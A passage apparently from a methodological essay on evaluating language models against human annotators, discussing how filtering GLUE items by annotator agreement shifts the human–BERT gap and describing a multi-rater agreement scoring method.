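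Leaving out contested items changes the comparison. When Nangia and Bowman kept only the GLUE items on which all five workers agreed, people's average rose to 93.7 and BERT's to 83.5, which widened people's lead from 6.6 points to 10.2. On the Quora questions, BERT's lead fell from 8.9 points to 3.1. They take this as a sign that vague guidelines had held people back. That is probably part of the explanation, but items on which five people agree are also the ones people find easy, so selecting them favours people. ContentBench has the opposite bias because it keeps the items on which three models agree.

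Nakamura and colleagues' method avoids both biases. It scores a model by its agreement with each of several people, and each person by their agreement with the others, so no single person's answers are treated as the truth. The method would work equally well for a few-shot test if the support examples were added to the codebook, but it would need several people to judge every query, which the 2018 FewRel test may not have had.
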